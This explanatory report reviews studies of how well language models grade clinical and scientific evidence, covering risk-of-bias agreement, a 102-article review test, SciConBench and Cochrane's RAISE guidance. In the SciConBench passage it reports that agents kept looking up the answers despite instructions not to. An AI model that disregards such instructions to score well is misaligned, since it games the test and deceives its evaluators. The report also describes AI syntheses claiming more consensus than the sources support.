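A research agent could fill in the whole ledger, including the grade, so researchers have tested how well models judge evidence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gave 22 open models short medical claims and asked them to rate the evidence for each on GRADE's four levels. Six models gave no usable answers without examples to follow. The rest had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the models' internal activity reached 47%.

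Because 48.5% of the test claims had the grade "low", a program that always answered "low" would have beaten the typical probe. A separate measure, which doesn't reward this strategy, shows that the probes did pick up some information, mostly from the wording. The models also received only a sentence, not the study behind it. For 96% of the graded claims, the "correct" grade came from ranking single trials by their risk of bias, which isn't how GRADE works. The test is therefore a poor guide to how a model would grade evidence it had read. It does show that asking a model to rate the sentences in a finished report, without their sources, is nearly useless.

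Most other tests give the model a full paper and ask about risk of bias, which is only one of GRADE's five reasons. They often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and an expert agree on 70% of trials and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.25. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

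In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI agreed with human ratings at κ values of 0.27–0.39 on Cochrane's original risk-of-bias tool. Agreement fell to 0.06–0.13 on the newer tool, RoB 2, which requires more interpretation, with every confidence interval including zero. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* describes the same pattern in earlier studies, where models exceeded 85% accuracy with a checklist that relied on finding explicit statements in the text but did much worse with RoB 2.

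Models did better in other studies. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that the model's overall ratings agreed with Cochrane's more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who reach about 80% agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models performed about as well as experts on multiple-choice questions about research into microbes and cancer.

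Results also vary outside clinical trials. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,423 medical education studies. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, depending on the aspect of quality. It was usually lowest for sampling, data analysis and the validity of the measurements, which matter most in the vendor's survey. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* compared a model's ratings of 110 papers with reviewers' ratings on a 26-item checklist. The ratings differed in a quarter of cases, although the model never made up information about a paper.

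Researchers have done less testing of how well AI tools rate a whole body of evidence. *ROBoto2* (2025) cites an earlier automated system that judged some aspects of quality well but others badly because it had too few examples to learn from.

### Page numbers and a ledger for 102 articles

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, late 2026) tested whether AI tools could both identify the sources of claims and grade the evidence behind them. It used a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 articles, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing. Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM each received all 102 articles as PDFs.

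The tools first built a database with a row for each article. Every quotation from Codex and Claude appeared word for word in the cited article, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classed 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. Codex therefore counted 84 substantial articles, while the review had found 18. A rater who relied on Codex's database would greatly overestimate the amount of research on the topic, even though all its quotations were genuine.

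Each tool then wrote a synthesis. The prompt required a source and page for every claim. It prohibited presenting repeated but unsupported claims as established facts, or using the word "consensus" unless the sources demonstrated one. Each synthesis had to end with a ledger listing each claim, the sources for and against it, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

Two experts who didn't know which tool had written each synthesis found all three largely accurate. In the section on where the literature agrees, however, all three were worded more confidently than the articles justified, and NotebookLM's described an "absolute consensus". One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do too, but the original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the cited pages would not reveal this error, because they contain it.

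The experts scored the ten themes of each synthesis, but the paper doesn't report whether the strength ratings in the ledgers were right. It covers one topic, with one run per tool, and the prompt may have encouraged caution over insight. Still, explicit instructions didn't prevent the overstatement, even with recent models. General prompts to verify figures had similarly limited effects in Pradhan and Goley's experiments.

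Grading evidence well also depends on finding the relevant studies. In a separate search test, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without a university login and 82 with one. Claude Code found 15 without a login and 79 with one. An agent without access would grade only part of the literature, probably without knowing which part was missing.

### AI conclusions compared with Cochrane reviews

Cochrane's systematic reviews gather the studies on a medical question and assess them by set rules, so they offer a standard for the conclusions AI tools reach. Researchers at Princeton turned them into a test called SciConBench, with about 9,110 questions. Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, explains that software splits each AI conclusion and the matching Cochrane conclusion into single facts. Precision measures how well the Cochrane conclusion supports the AI's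 facts, and recall measures how many of Cochrane's facts the AI covers. The two combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. If its precision and recall were equal, each would be about 34%. The researchers had blocked the Cochrane reviews and other review articles because agents kept looking up the answers despite instructions not to, so the agents had to reproduce work that takes experts months. A correct fact could also lower the score if Cochrane's conclusion didn't mention it. The o3 model is also no longer recent.

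The results for public tools are more relevant to ordinary users, because those tools could find the reviews. At least one claim contradicted the Cochrane review in 50.8% of conclusions from OpenEvidence (a tool for doctors), 56.3% from Google's AI Overviews and 59.0% from Google's AI Mode. These rates are for whole conclusions, so the rate for individual claims could be much lower. For example, if each conclusion had ten claims and each claim had an independent 7% chance of contradicting the review, about 52% of conclusions would contain a contradiction.

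Some contradictions may also arise because the tools drew on studies newer than those the review covered. Jung suspects that the tools failed when weighing and combining evidence, but the scores alone can't show whether they instead failed to find the review. It therefore helps users to look first for an existing systematic review, which usually includes grades for the evidence.

### What Cochrane and its partners advise

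RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis) is guidance backed by Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support evidence reviews. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, date the first version to September 2024 and say it grew into three papers in 2025. Cochrane (2026) describes it as living guidance, meaning its authors keep updating it. The latest version the sources describe is from April 2026.

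*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists five ratings for a use of AI: acceptable, acceptable with human verification, acceptable after validation within the review, exploratory only, and not acceptable. The current advice for every tool built on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations", which means checking the tool's output or testing the tool on the review in question.

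Thomas and Hair place quality assessment among the uses that need validation within the review. For instance, a team would rate some of its own studies by hand and compare the results with the model's before relying on it for the rest. Thomas and Hair also warn in their slides that "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* reports that, according to RAISE, tools for applying GRADE are still in development and language models shouldn't combine results across studies. Nested Knowledge sells review software and says the summary is its own interpretation, but these points don't favour its products.

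RAISE doesn't set a minimum accuracy for tools because the field hasn't agreed on one. Cochrane has set limits for its own trial of AI tools. For example, it will stop using a tool for data extraction if major errors exceed 3%. Flemyng lists similar limits for screening studies and for ease of use, but none for judging bias or certainty.

### Time, disagreement and false authority

Grading evidence by hand is slow. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an estimate of 30–60 minutes to assess one study, so a report with 100 cited studies would take 50–100 hours. In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, ChatGPT-4o needed only about 33 seconds per article, and the three models tested were right on 81–83% of ratings. ChatGPT-4o also gave nearly the same ratings when it assessed the studies again, so repeating the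 question would have exposed few of its mistakes. A person can also save time by grading only the claims a decision depends on. If there are five such claims, with one study behind each, assessing those studies takes 2.5–5 hours.

Human raters also disagree. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' ratings for selective reporting matched those of one group of reviewers 93.8% of the time and those of Cochrane's reviewers 73.8% of the time. If both comparisons used the same trials, the two groups of reviewers must have disagreed on at least 20% of them. The two experts in the Spanish plume test gave identical scores only 24% of the time. GRADE doesn't remove such disagreements, but it shows where they are. Two people might disagree about whether to rate the vendor's survey low or very low, but neither rating would support the claim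 that "research shows that 60% of firms save time".

Scoring sources by format would be quicker, but it would mark down good preprints. GRADE doesn't mark a study down for being a preprint. Its ratings depend on how researchers did the study and whether other studies agree. A rule that accepted only journal articles would have allowed the *Cureus* article on dark circles and excluded many of the experiments on AI models. Peer review can still catch errors, so someone relying on a preprint has more to check. İlter's 17% figure came from a preprint with a serious extraction fault, though the author also corrected it in a preprint.

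The most serious worry about automatic grading is that it can lend authority to the weak claims it is meant to expose. "Moderate certainty (GRADE)" looks like an expert panel's judgment, even if a model produced it in seconds from an abstract. Other models may accept the grade too, as the cheaper models in *LaunderBench* did with nearly all the wrong labels they received. If an agent's grade enters a published report, a later writer could cite it as an independent assessment.

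Dividing the work between a model and a person reduces this risk. Models are better at finding explicit facts than at judging how much weight those facts deserve, so a model could fill in the ledger's rows for sample and original wording, each with a link to the passage. A person can check those entries against the survey in a minute or two. The same person should then set the grade and record their name and reasons beside it.
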